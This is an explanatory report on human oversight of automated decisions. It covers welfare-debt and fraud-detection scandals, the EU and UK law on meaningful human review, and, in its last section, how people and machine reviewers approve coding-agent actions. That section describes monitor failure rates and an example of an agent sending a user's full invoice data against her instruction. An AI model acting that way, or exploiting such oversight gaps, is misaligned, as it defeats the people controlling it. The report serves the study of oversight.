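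Suppose someone earns A$2,600 a fortnight for 10 fortnights without claiming benefit, then has no work for 16 fortnights and claims benefit in each. Her annual pay is A$26,000, so averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 16 in which she correctly reported earning nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified rule), an income of A$1,000 reduces it by A$450. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of 16 × A$450, or A$7,200, although she owes nothing. Robodebt could also add a 10% penalty, raising the total to A$7,920.

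The annual figure in this example is correct, but the timing is wrong. If the employer had given the exact dates, the software would have spread the A$26,000 over the 10 fortnights she worked and found no debt. But employers only had to give the financial year. Averaging over a year is accurate for people with steady pay all year, who are the least likely to need benefits.

### The work that officers used to do

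The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, compared the scheme with the Department of Human Services' earlier process, and Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the comparison. Before Robodebt, staff investigated about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to give more specific pay records. Under Robodebt, a discrepancy that had previously been only a reason to investigate was enough to create a debt unless the recipient could disprove it.

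The department planned about 867,000 reviews covering three financial years, or roughly 14 times as many per year as before. It could do this only by giving most of the officers' work to recipients. They had to find evidence of their pay from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had closed. The department left the compliance team's phone number off its letters so that people would respond online. According to a whistle-blower quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, officers weren't allowed to check the automated results against evidence that recipients had already supplied.

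Robodebt was in effect a veto window, because the decision stood unless the recipient stopped it. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, so even if all of them had corrected their figures, the other 60% would have had debts based on averaging. By late January 2017, the share with such debts in the online scheme was 76%, or 99,404 people. It may have been higher than 60% partly because responding could backfire. Some people logged on and confirmed their annual total, which was accurate, with no warning that the software would then average it.

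Having staff do the work didn't solve the problem by itself. The department also ran a manual version in 2015, in which officers used the same tax data to raise debts when recipients didn't reply. Officials who must apply a bad rule and can't collect other evidence will raise the same wrong debts, though more slowly.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averaged pay couldn't prove a debt. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) puts the unlawful claims at A$1.763 billion or more against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. Some of these people had been overpaid, but without fortnightly pay records the department couldn't tell them apart from those who owed nothing.

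The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The government settled a class action over the scheme, and group members received about A$112 million in 2022. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence their lawyers hadn't seen, which led to a second settlement. Under the terms in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), the government pays up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, without admitting liability. The court approved the settlement in June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who chose an individual assessment should start receiving payments in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

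### Fraud findings in Michigan

Robodebt claimed that people owed money, but Michigan's software, MiDAS, also found them guilty of fraud, which depends on intent. According to *Scott v. Dep't of Labor & Econ. Opportunity*, when MiDAS detected a discrepancy in someone's records, it sent them a multiple-choice questionnaire asking, among other things, whether they had deliberately given false information. State law set penalties at 400% of the overpayment, according to the Associated Press (2017), so an alleged overpayment of $1,000 could lead to a demand for $5,000.

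An innocent discrepancy could lead to a finding of fraud. Northern Express reports the case of a claimant named Martin, whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She halved each payment and reported the result as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she had earned in each week, so the figures didn't match, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name.

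The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed its findings from October 2013 to August 2015 in two groups. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the figures for the first group, and the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives those for the second.

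| How the agency had reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 22,427 | 20,965 (93%) |
| By computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 of about 28,000, by May 2017 | 6,872 (47.5%) |

The Associated Press gave the second rate as about 44%, but the agency's own counts work out at 47.5%.

The error rate was half as high in the second group, but this may have more to do with reaching claimants than with the judgment of the staff. Cases were not assigned to the two groups at random. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) explains that the agency had also been in contact with claimants in the second group. The first group probably included more people who never saw the questionnaire and so had no chance to explain themselves.

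A reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was innocent either. In 72% of the reversals in the second group, the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter and used this as evidence that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefit. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. Reviewers reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. Some of the people cleared may therefore have broken the rules. Reversals for all other reasons made up about 13% of the cases reviewed. That figure can't be compared with the 93%, because averaging probably caused many of the fully automatic findings too.

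The second group suggests that some human involvement may not be enough. Staff took part in those cases, but the agency still couldn't support nearly half of the findings. Most of the trouble came from an averaging rule that officials applied along with the computer, as in Australia's manual scheme.

Reports disagree on the share of fraud findings that the agency finally reversed. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) puts it at 85%, while SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* puts it at nearly 70%. Applying the two rates in the table to all the cases gives about 68%, so the lower figure seems more likely. SBAM also reports that the agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. An agency that collects such penalties has less reason to look for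 its own mistakes.

The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and a later state law requires a person to verify each one.

### Choosing whom to investigate

Dutch tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers, most of them from low-income families, of childcare benefit fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The scandal brought down the government. The software had a narrower task than MiDAS. It scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship (DutchNews.nl, 2021).

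An official could review every file flagged by its score before anyone lost money, but that review may leave the model's bias untouched. Suppose two groups of 10,000 parents fill in their forms equally accurately, and a model flags 5% of one group and 15% of the other. If an official wrongly accuses one in ten of the flagged parents in each group, she accuses 50 innocent people in the first group and 150 in the second. She treats every flagged file alike, but she can't detect the imbalance from those files because she never sees the applications the model didn't flag.

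Someone has to check a random sample of all applications to find the imbalance. Sending reviewers only the riskiest cases saves them time, as it did with the agent's actions earlier, but an investigation can itself harm a family that depends on the money. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reported that in May 2026 a Dutch commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

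### Automatic approval, human refusal

One possible rule is to let software approve claims alone but require a person to make every decision against a claimant. A wrong refusal can leave someone unable to pay the rent, whereas taxpayers share the cost of a wrong approval and each lose only a small amount. The rule also saves staff time, because most claims are presumably valid.

An example from US health insurance supports the first half of this rule. In 2023, states were rechecking who still qualified for Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, and for CHIP, a related programme for children. If a state can confirm from its own data that someone is still eligible, federal rules require it to renew their cover without asking for more information. The family doesn't have to respond, so a lost letter doesn't affect the renewal.

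In many states, however, the software applied this test to whole households. Suppose the income limit is 133% of the poverty line for adults and 200% for children, and a family's income is 150%. The state should renew the child's cover and ask for more information about the parent. The software renewed neither, and the child could lose cover if the family didn't return the forms. CMS's *Ensuring Compliance with Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal Requirements* (2023), a letter from the federal agency in charge, lists children with an adult in the programme among those most commonly affected.

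CBS News reported that 29 states and the District of Columbia had the problem. The federal government made them pause these removals and restore coverage to nearly 500,000 people, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023).

Using less automation was no safer. Texas renewed almost no one's Medicaid coverage automatically, yet it had removed between 500,000 and 750,000 children, according to Georgetown CCF's *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors* (2023). That total is high partly because Texas has many children, and some of those removed no longer qualified. But Georgetown CCF's *CMS Reveals States Are Incorrectly Processing Ex Parte Renewals* (2023) cites a federal projection that 74% of the children removed nationwide would still be eligible.

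In these states, a child could lose cover without the software rejecting them. If the software failed to renew the child's cover and nobody returned a form, the child was removed. A rule that requires a person to approve refusals would miss these cases unless it also applies to removals for not responding.

Until 2022, Australian officials had to reduce or cancel a jobseeker's payments after repeated failures to do things such as apply for jobs or attend interviews. A law passed that year required a person to consider the jobseeker's circumstances first. But the software was not updated to match, and it automatically cancelled payments for 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, according to AAP's *Welfare recipient payments were unlawfully cancelled*. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found in a 2025 report subtitled *When the Law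 Is Changed but the System Isn't* that these cancellations were unlawful. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* adds that parliament had told the responsible department to set up a framework of digital protections, which it never did.

The legal duty didn't help these 964 people because the software could still cancel a payment without an official. It would have been more effective for the payment system to block any cancellation that lacked a recorded decision by a named person. That still wouldn't guarantee that the person had considered the case, since Cigna's doctors signed refusals without opening the files. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations said in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* that it would pay compensation and that cancellations would stay paused until it could show that the process was lawful.

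### Wrong payments and slow ones

Automatic approval can be expensive. After March 2020, Michigan overpaid more than $6 billion in unemployment benefits on claims that its unemployment agency should have flagged for possible fraud, according to an audit reported in Axios' *Michigan cracks down on unemployment fraud* (2023). International fraud rings were targeting unemployment agencies at the time, and a ring that finds a way to get one false claim approved can submit thousands more.

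A wrong approval can also harm the person who receives the money. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) reported that 648,000 people might have to repay benefits after the state changed its rules. Having to repay money already spent on rent may be worse than an early refusal. Automatic approval is therefore much safer for claimants if the agency can't later recover the money from people who answered its questions honestly.

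Human review of refusals can leave claimants without an income while they wait. During the pandemic, Michigan stopped paying 340,000 claims that MiDAS had flagged and assigned about 600 staff to review them, according to Deadline Detroit. The official in charge acknowledged that many of these claimants were legitimate. Each reviewer had about 570 claims, so at 20 claims a day the last claimant would wait almost six weeks. By December 2022 the backlog had grown to about 800,000 open fraud investigations, and the agency had made no payments on nearly 80% of them, Michigan Capitol Confidential reported.

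The agency has to decide whether to pay flagged claimants while it reviews their claims. Suppose a claimant is due $300 a week and the review takes six weeks. If 80% of flagged claims are genuine, paying during the review loses $1,800 on each of the other 20%, an average of $360 per flagged claim. It also spares four out of five claimants six weeks without money. If only 10% are genuine, the average loss is $1,620, and withholding payment is much easier to defend. The agency can estimate the share that are genuine by first investigating a small random sample of flagged claims in full.

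Officials can also be biased and inconsistent, and Green argued that requiring their approval may only make a flawed system look legitimate. Michigan's second group of cases gives that argument some support. But officials can look for missing information, which MiDAS didn't do. In 15% of the reversals in that group, reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new. In another 7.5%, they used information that had arrived after the original decision.

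This suggests that a refusal should require specific evidence as well as a person's approval. Under Robodebt, the evidence could have been payslips or dated pay records from the employer. Software can check whether such records are on file and block the debt if they aren't. A tired or biased official could still misread the records, but couldn't create a debt from an annual average alone.

### Why appeals correct so few mistakes

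A right to appeal corrects a mistaken decision only if the person receives the notice, understands it, appeals in time and wins. If 70% of people receive the notice, 60% of those understand it, 30% of those appeal in time and 80% of those win, appeals correct only about 10% of the mistakes. These percentages are invented, but each of the first three steps failed for many people in Australia and Michigan.

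Robodebt letters went to old postal addresses and to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked, so some people first learned of a debt from a debt collector. In Michigan, a lawsuit alleged that MiDAS had sent its questions to online accounts whose owners never saw them, the Associated Press reported. The state's auditor found that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, so people couldn't appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The Michigan Court of Appeals was still dealing with a dispute over notice in *Scott v Department of Labor and Economic Opportunity* (2023), the case of a woman whose benefits had ended in 2014.

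Those who did receive a notice often couldn't tell what to challenge. Robodebt's notices didn't explain how the department had calculated the debt. Martin, the Michigan claimant, learned the details of the accusation only at the end of her case. A right to contest an automated decision, such as the one in European data-protection law, does little for people who don't know there is anything to contest.

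A successful appeal may not help other people with the same kind of decision against them. Members of Australia's appeals tribunal cancelled some Robodebts because averaging income couldn't prove what someone had earned. That reasoning applied to hundreds of thousands of other debts, but the department corrected only the individual cases, didn't appeal and went on averaging. The tribunal didn't publish its decisions at that level, so other recipients had little chance of hearing about them. In Michigan, only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed were upheld. People who appeal aren't typical, but a rate that low should have prompted the state to stop and check the rest.

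Outside oversight failed too. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt and concluded that it followed the law, and ministers cited this against their critics. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues as they prepared the proposal in 2015. It cleared four other people.

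The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the department generally stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, and that the tribunal's successor publish important decisions. It also recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. An independent expert could then find a mistake like income averaging before anyone receives a demand for money.

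## What does the law accept as a human decision?

In Michigan, staff took part in thousands of fraud findings that the state later couldn't support. EU and UK law gives people extra rights against decisions like these if they are fully automated. An organisation can try to avoid those rights by placing an employee at the end of the process, so courts and regulators have had to work out how much the employee must do for the decision to count as human.

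### Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018, and its Article 22 restricts automated decisions about people. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union listed three conditions, all of which a case must meet:

- Someone or something has made a decision about a person. The Court reads "decision" broadly.
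- The decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (using personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's reliability or health).
- It has legal effects or affects the person about as seriously. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

The Court treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can't make such decisions even if nobody objects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, such as health records.

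Under every exception, the person affected by the decision must be able to get human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. But this intervention comes after the decision and only on request, so it works like an appeal rather than ratification. If a lender automatically refuses 1,000 applicants who consented to automated decisions, and 30 of them ask for human review, nobody reads the other 970 applications.

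### When a credit score is the decision

The Court first ruled on Article 22 in 2023, in what is usually called the SCHUFA judgment, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, such as banks, made the actual decisions.

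If that argument had succeeded, she couldn't have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain a decision it hadn't made, and the bank couldn't have explained the score because it didn't know how it was calculated. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, and the referring German court doubted that German law provided one.

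Even if a person at the bank signed the refusal, that didn't decide the case. The Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score leads to a refusal in almost all cases. It didn't examine what the bank's staff did with each application, so the judgment gives lenders little guidance on how much review would be enough.

A high refusal rate is also only indirect evidence of reliance. Suppose a bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores. If its loan officers would have refused 90% of them without seeing the scores, the scores change few outcomes. If the officers would have refused only 40%, the scores change the outcome in more than half of these cases. The bank could measure this by hiding the score from officers in a random sample of applications, much as Anthropic's researchers used a coin flip to measure an agent's influence on analysts.

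### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D in the UK's version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* apply the new articles to decisions made since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

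A British lender can refuse loans automatically without meeting one of the three EU exceptions, provided it doesn't use sensitive data or rely on a legal basis that the Act excludes. It must tell applicants about the decision and let them respond, contest it and get human intervention. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes this as a move from a ban with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards.

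The UK approach suits decisions that can't wait. The ICO gives the example of a bank automatically freezing an account because of suspected fraud. A thief could empty the account while the bank waited for an employee to approve the freeze, whereas a customer can challenge a mistaken freeze afterwards. The approach suits demands like Robodebt's much less well, because many people never learned that they had something to challenge.

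The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains what makes a person's involvement meaningful:

- Authority: the reviewer can change the decision and has the discretion to do so.
- Competence: she has the training to understand how the system works, what its limits are and what could go wrong.
- Information: she considers the relevant data and factors behind the decision.
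- Timing: she reviews the decision before it takes effect, while she can still change it.

Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement in a decision. Occasional spot checks don't count either, because the decisions that nobody checks are still solely automated. Sending only the riskiest half of cases to a reviewer can be the most efficient arrangement, but an employer that does this has to provide the legal safeguards for the other half.

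The draft sets no minimum time for a review, but a reviewer who spends 1.2 seconds on a case, as Cigna's doctors did on average, can hardly have considered the data behind it. In 2019 the ICO had also said that reviewers should feel confident that their employer won't penalise them for overriding the system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). An employer that ranks reviewers by speed would probably undermine that confidence even if it never punished anyone.

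A simple rule that people set beforehand may fall outside the Act. If a business decides which payment cards to accept, software that rejects the others isn't making a decision of its own, according to the ICO. Many hard limits work like this. But the exemption applies only if the software doesn't evaluate anyone's personal information. Robodebt also applied a fixed rule, but it used people's pay records to work out what they supposedly owed, so it would probably count as making decisions.

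These tests could change. The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), and the ICO must also write a statutory code that courts will have to take into account. If Parliament approves, ministers can define meaningful human involvement for particular kinds of case. A future government could use that power to require more of reviewers, or to accept a check that the ICO would now call a rubber stamp.

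### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Whereas Article 22 of the GDPR concerns individual decisions, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and parts of public administration.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the overseer be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and stop the system safely. *EU AI Act human oversight* points out that the article also names automation bias and requires oversight measures to help people stay aware of it. Awareness may not help much by itself, because a machine can influence people without their noticing, as happened in Anthropic's trial.

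Article 26 separately requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024).

Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally doesn't require a person to approve each output. Having someone watch a hiring tool, with the power to switch it off, might satisfy Article 14, but the tool's rejections could still be solely automated decisions under the GDPR. An employer in the EU therefore has to consider both laws.

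The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation prevents the second person from copying the first, but both may misjudge the same blurred photograph, just as Bybit's three signers trusted the same false page.

*Article 14* on euaiact.com also exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. A false match in those fields can lead to an arrest, so the people with the most to lose may have only one reviewer, or none.

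These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, which became law in July 2026. EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the new dates:

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Used in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
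| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Intended for public authorities, including older systems | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A company that puts a hiring tool on the market in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design may therefore never have to comply. The amendments did not change Article 14, but they allow the Commission to limit such requirements for some products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. They also relaxed a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. They must still choose competent overseers.

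### Refusing treatment and making contracts

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is much more specific about who must decide. A health insurer's software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do that, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and circumstances. Software can still approve care on its own, so the law comes close to the rule of automatic approval and human refusal.

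SB 1120's duty to consider the patient's history matters more than its requirement that the reviewer be licensed, since doctors had already signed Cigna's refusals. Under the bill, a doctor's signature wouldn't be enough if the doctor hadn't considered that history. To prove whether the doctor had, a regulator would still need records of which files the doctor opened, and a hurried doctor can open a file without reading it.

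In the United States, by contrast, contract law allows the electronic agents of two parties to form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. This rule comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted. An electronic agent here is any program that acts without a person reviewing each action, so the term covers much simpler software than today's AI agents. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

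If a shop's purchasing software orders 6,000 kettles from a supplier's software instead of 600, the shop can't escape the contract merely by showing that no employee approved the order. It might still rely on the ordinary law of mistake, for example if the supplier knew the quantity was wrong. The model law gives more protection to an individual who makes a slip when dealing with a machine. A customer who types 10 instead of 1 on a website that gives no chance to correct the error can usually cancel if she reports the error promptly and hasn't benefited from the goods.

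This difference seems reasonable. The shop chose the software, can set a hard limit on its orders and would have kept the savings if the software had worked. A patient whose insurer uses software to refuse treatment has no such control and gets none of the savings. Also, if every automated order needed proof of human approval, suppliers could never be sure that a sale was final.

### Being present and being able to change the result

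When the ICO examined automated recruitment tools, most employers said that the tools only supported decisions, because a manager selected the candidates. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a case in which software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager can see all their answers and has been trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated.

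The manager was present, had authority to change the result and pressed the button herself, but she had almost no influence on who was rejected. She focused on the people the software favoured, although those it had marked down were the ones who most needed someone to look for a mistake. Under California's approach, by contrast, a refusal needs the most human attention. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff reported automating rejections entirely.

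The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of ways to check oversight, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure how well it works. A checklist would show that this manager had training, authority and access to the answers. To find out whether she catches mistakes, the employer could plant fictional applications from well-qualified people and have the software mark them red. A low override rate in real cases would be weaker evidence, because the software might usually have been right.

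But the legal test applies to each decision, and an average can't show whether the manager properly considered a particular candidate. To show that, the employer needs a record, made at the time, of what she opened and why she made her decision. Her written reasons may not prove much by themselves, since most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial justified their choices with the agent's own arguments. The GDPR requires the organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies, so the organisation, rather than the candidate, bears the risk of missing records.

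If the law accepts a weak human check as meaningful, job candidates can end up worse off than if their rejections were openly automatic. In the UK, an employer that admits its rejections are automatic must tell candidates about them and give them a way to have a person review the decision. If a manager's glance counted as meaningful involvement, candidates would lose those rights and gain almost nothing in return.

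## What happens when AI agents ask their users for permission?

Someone who approves a coding agent's commands meets most of the UK regulator's tests for a human reviewer. She can refuse, she usually understands what the commands do, and she decides before they run. But the agent may ask her dozens or hundreds of times a day while she is busy with other work. Companies that make these agents have recently measured how well people do this job, and several now let users hand it to a machine reviewer, a separate model that approves or blocks the agent's proposed actions.

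### One command's route through a coding agent

Suppose a developer tells an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, and a team usually keeps copies on a shared server as well as on its own computers. The agent lists the branches, picks some that match a pattern and proposes a command that would delete them from the shared server. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts this example from the company's log of real incidents. It describes three steps that an action goes through in auto mode, the setting that uses a machine reviewer:

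1. Fixed rules let through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file or searching for text. Users can add rules of their own.
2. The agent can edit files inside the project folder without asking, because developers can inspect and reverse those edits with version-control software.
3. Everything else, including the deletion command, goes to the machine reviewer.

The reviewer should block the deletion because the request was vague, the command is hard to undo, and the developer may have meant only the copies on her own computer. In manual mode, the agent would ask her to approve the deletion herself, along with most edits.

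Agents can ask for permission less often if they run in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which a program can reach only certain files and usually not the internet. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most commands in a sandbox and needs approval only for those that have to reach outside it.

Claude Code's machine reviewer starts with a quick yes-or-no filter that errs on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it before deciding. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. After a block, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

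Claude Code users can also turn off nearly all the checks. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, rules that forbid a particular tool or command still apply even then, so they are the closest thing the product has to a hard limit.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026) report almost the same figure, 97.1%, from a week of use of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Kiro prompted users for permission before 15.8% of its actions, so a user would answer 158 prompts per 1,000 actions and refuse about five.

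A high approval rate doesn't by itself show whether people review commands carefully. If 1% of the proposed commands are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Someone who refuses 3% of commands at random approves 97%, the same rate as Claude Code's users, but catches only 3% of the harmful ones.

Anthropic contrasts the 97% with how users respond to whole plans from Claude Code, which they reject 39% of the time. This suggests that people read plans more closely, but a user may also reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they step in. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The 39% therefore mostly measures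 disagreement and isn't a detection rate for dangerous plans.

Many users turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approvals off, as did 13.4% of Kiro sessions in the week that Amazon sampled. In Claude Code, 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A fair assessment of permission prompts has to include these sessions, because prompts catch nothing when they are switched off.

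For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that someone who keeps approving the same kind of request may be doing so out of fatigue rather than agreement. A tool that learns its rules from past approvals could then permanently allow actions that the person approved only because they were tired.

Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent run for longer without approving each step, but also interrupt it more often. They have in effect moved from approving actions beforehand to monitoring the agent and stopping it when necessary.

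### An experiment with a planted command

To measure how many dangerous commands people stop, Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid professional testers. It hired them through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its machine reviewer.

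The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the machine reviewer stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also published how many commands only one of them stopped, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Machine reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

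Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely better than the machine reviewer alone. People refused about 15% of the commands the machine blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the machine's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it let through, but they caught only 6. The commands that got past the machine seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

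The inequality from earlier in this report can be used to estimate roughly what the extra human check is worth. Suppose that 1% of an agent's actions are dangerous, that each would cause a $10,000 loss, and that the machine reviewer has already blocked 89% of them. A person who catches 5% of the rest saves about 57 cents per action, but each review in the earlier example cost $11.96. If each loss were $1 million instead, the person would save about $57 per action, which is more than the review costs.

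People also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the machine reviewer's rate stayed the same. Turan's fatigue simulation assumed a similar decline, but its exhausted reviewer still judged 20% of requests correctly, better than these testers did when fresh. Some of the decline may not be due to fatigue, because testers who click through prompts without reading them reach the fiftieth sooner, so the later figure may include more people who were careless from the start.

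The 13.6% may be too low for real work. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at stake, whereas a developer whose company could lose its customer records has more reason to read the requests. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic also makes the machine reviewer, so it had an interest in the result. Only a very large bias could explain the whole gap between 14% and 89%, but the gap could easily be larger or smaller in other settings.

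The experiment measured only detection, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic separately tested an earlier version of its machine reviewer on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Users refuse 3% of prompts, and most prompts are presumably for harmless actions, though some refusals will be matters of taste. So the machine's advantage doesn't appear to come from being stricter overall.

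### Why people approve

A permission prompt may not contain what the person needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Several steps later, the agent copies the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a user who sees only this request cannot tell that it breaks her instruction.

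The researchers tested how much better people do with more information. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided the volunteers among four versions of the approval screen:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
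| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped. The benefit of arranging it well is less certain. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and scenarios, the effect could have been anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The best screen took twice as long to read as the plainest. At 100 requests a day, a person would spend 55 minutes reading instead of 27, so a company that wants people to read better prompts probably has to send them fewer.

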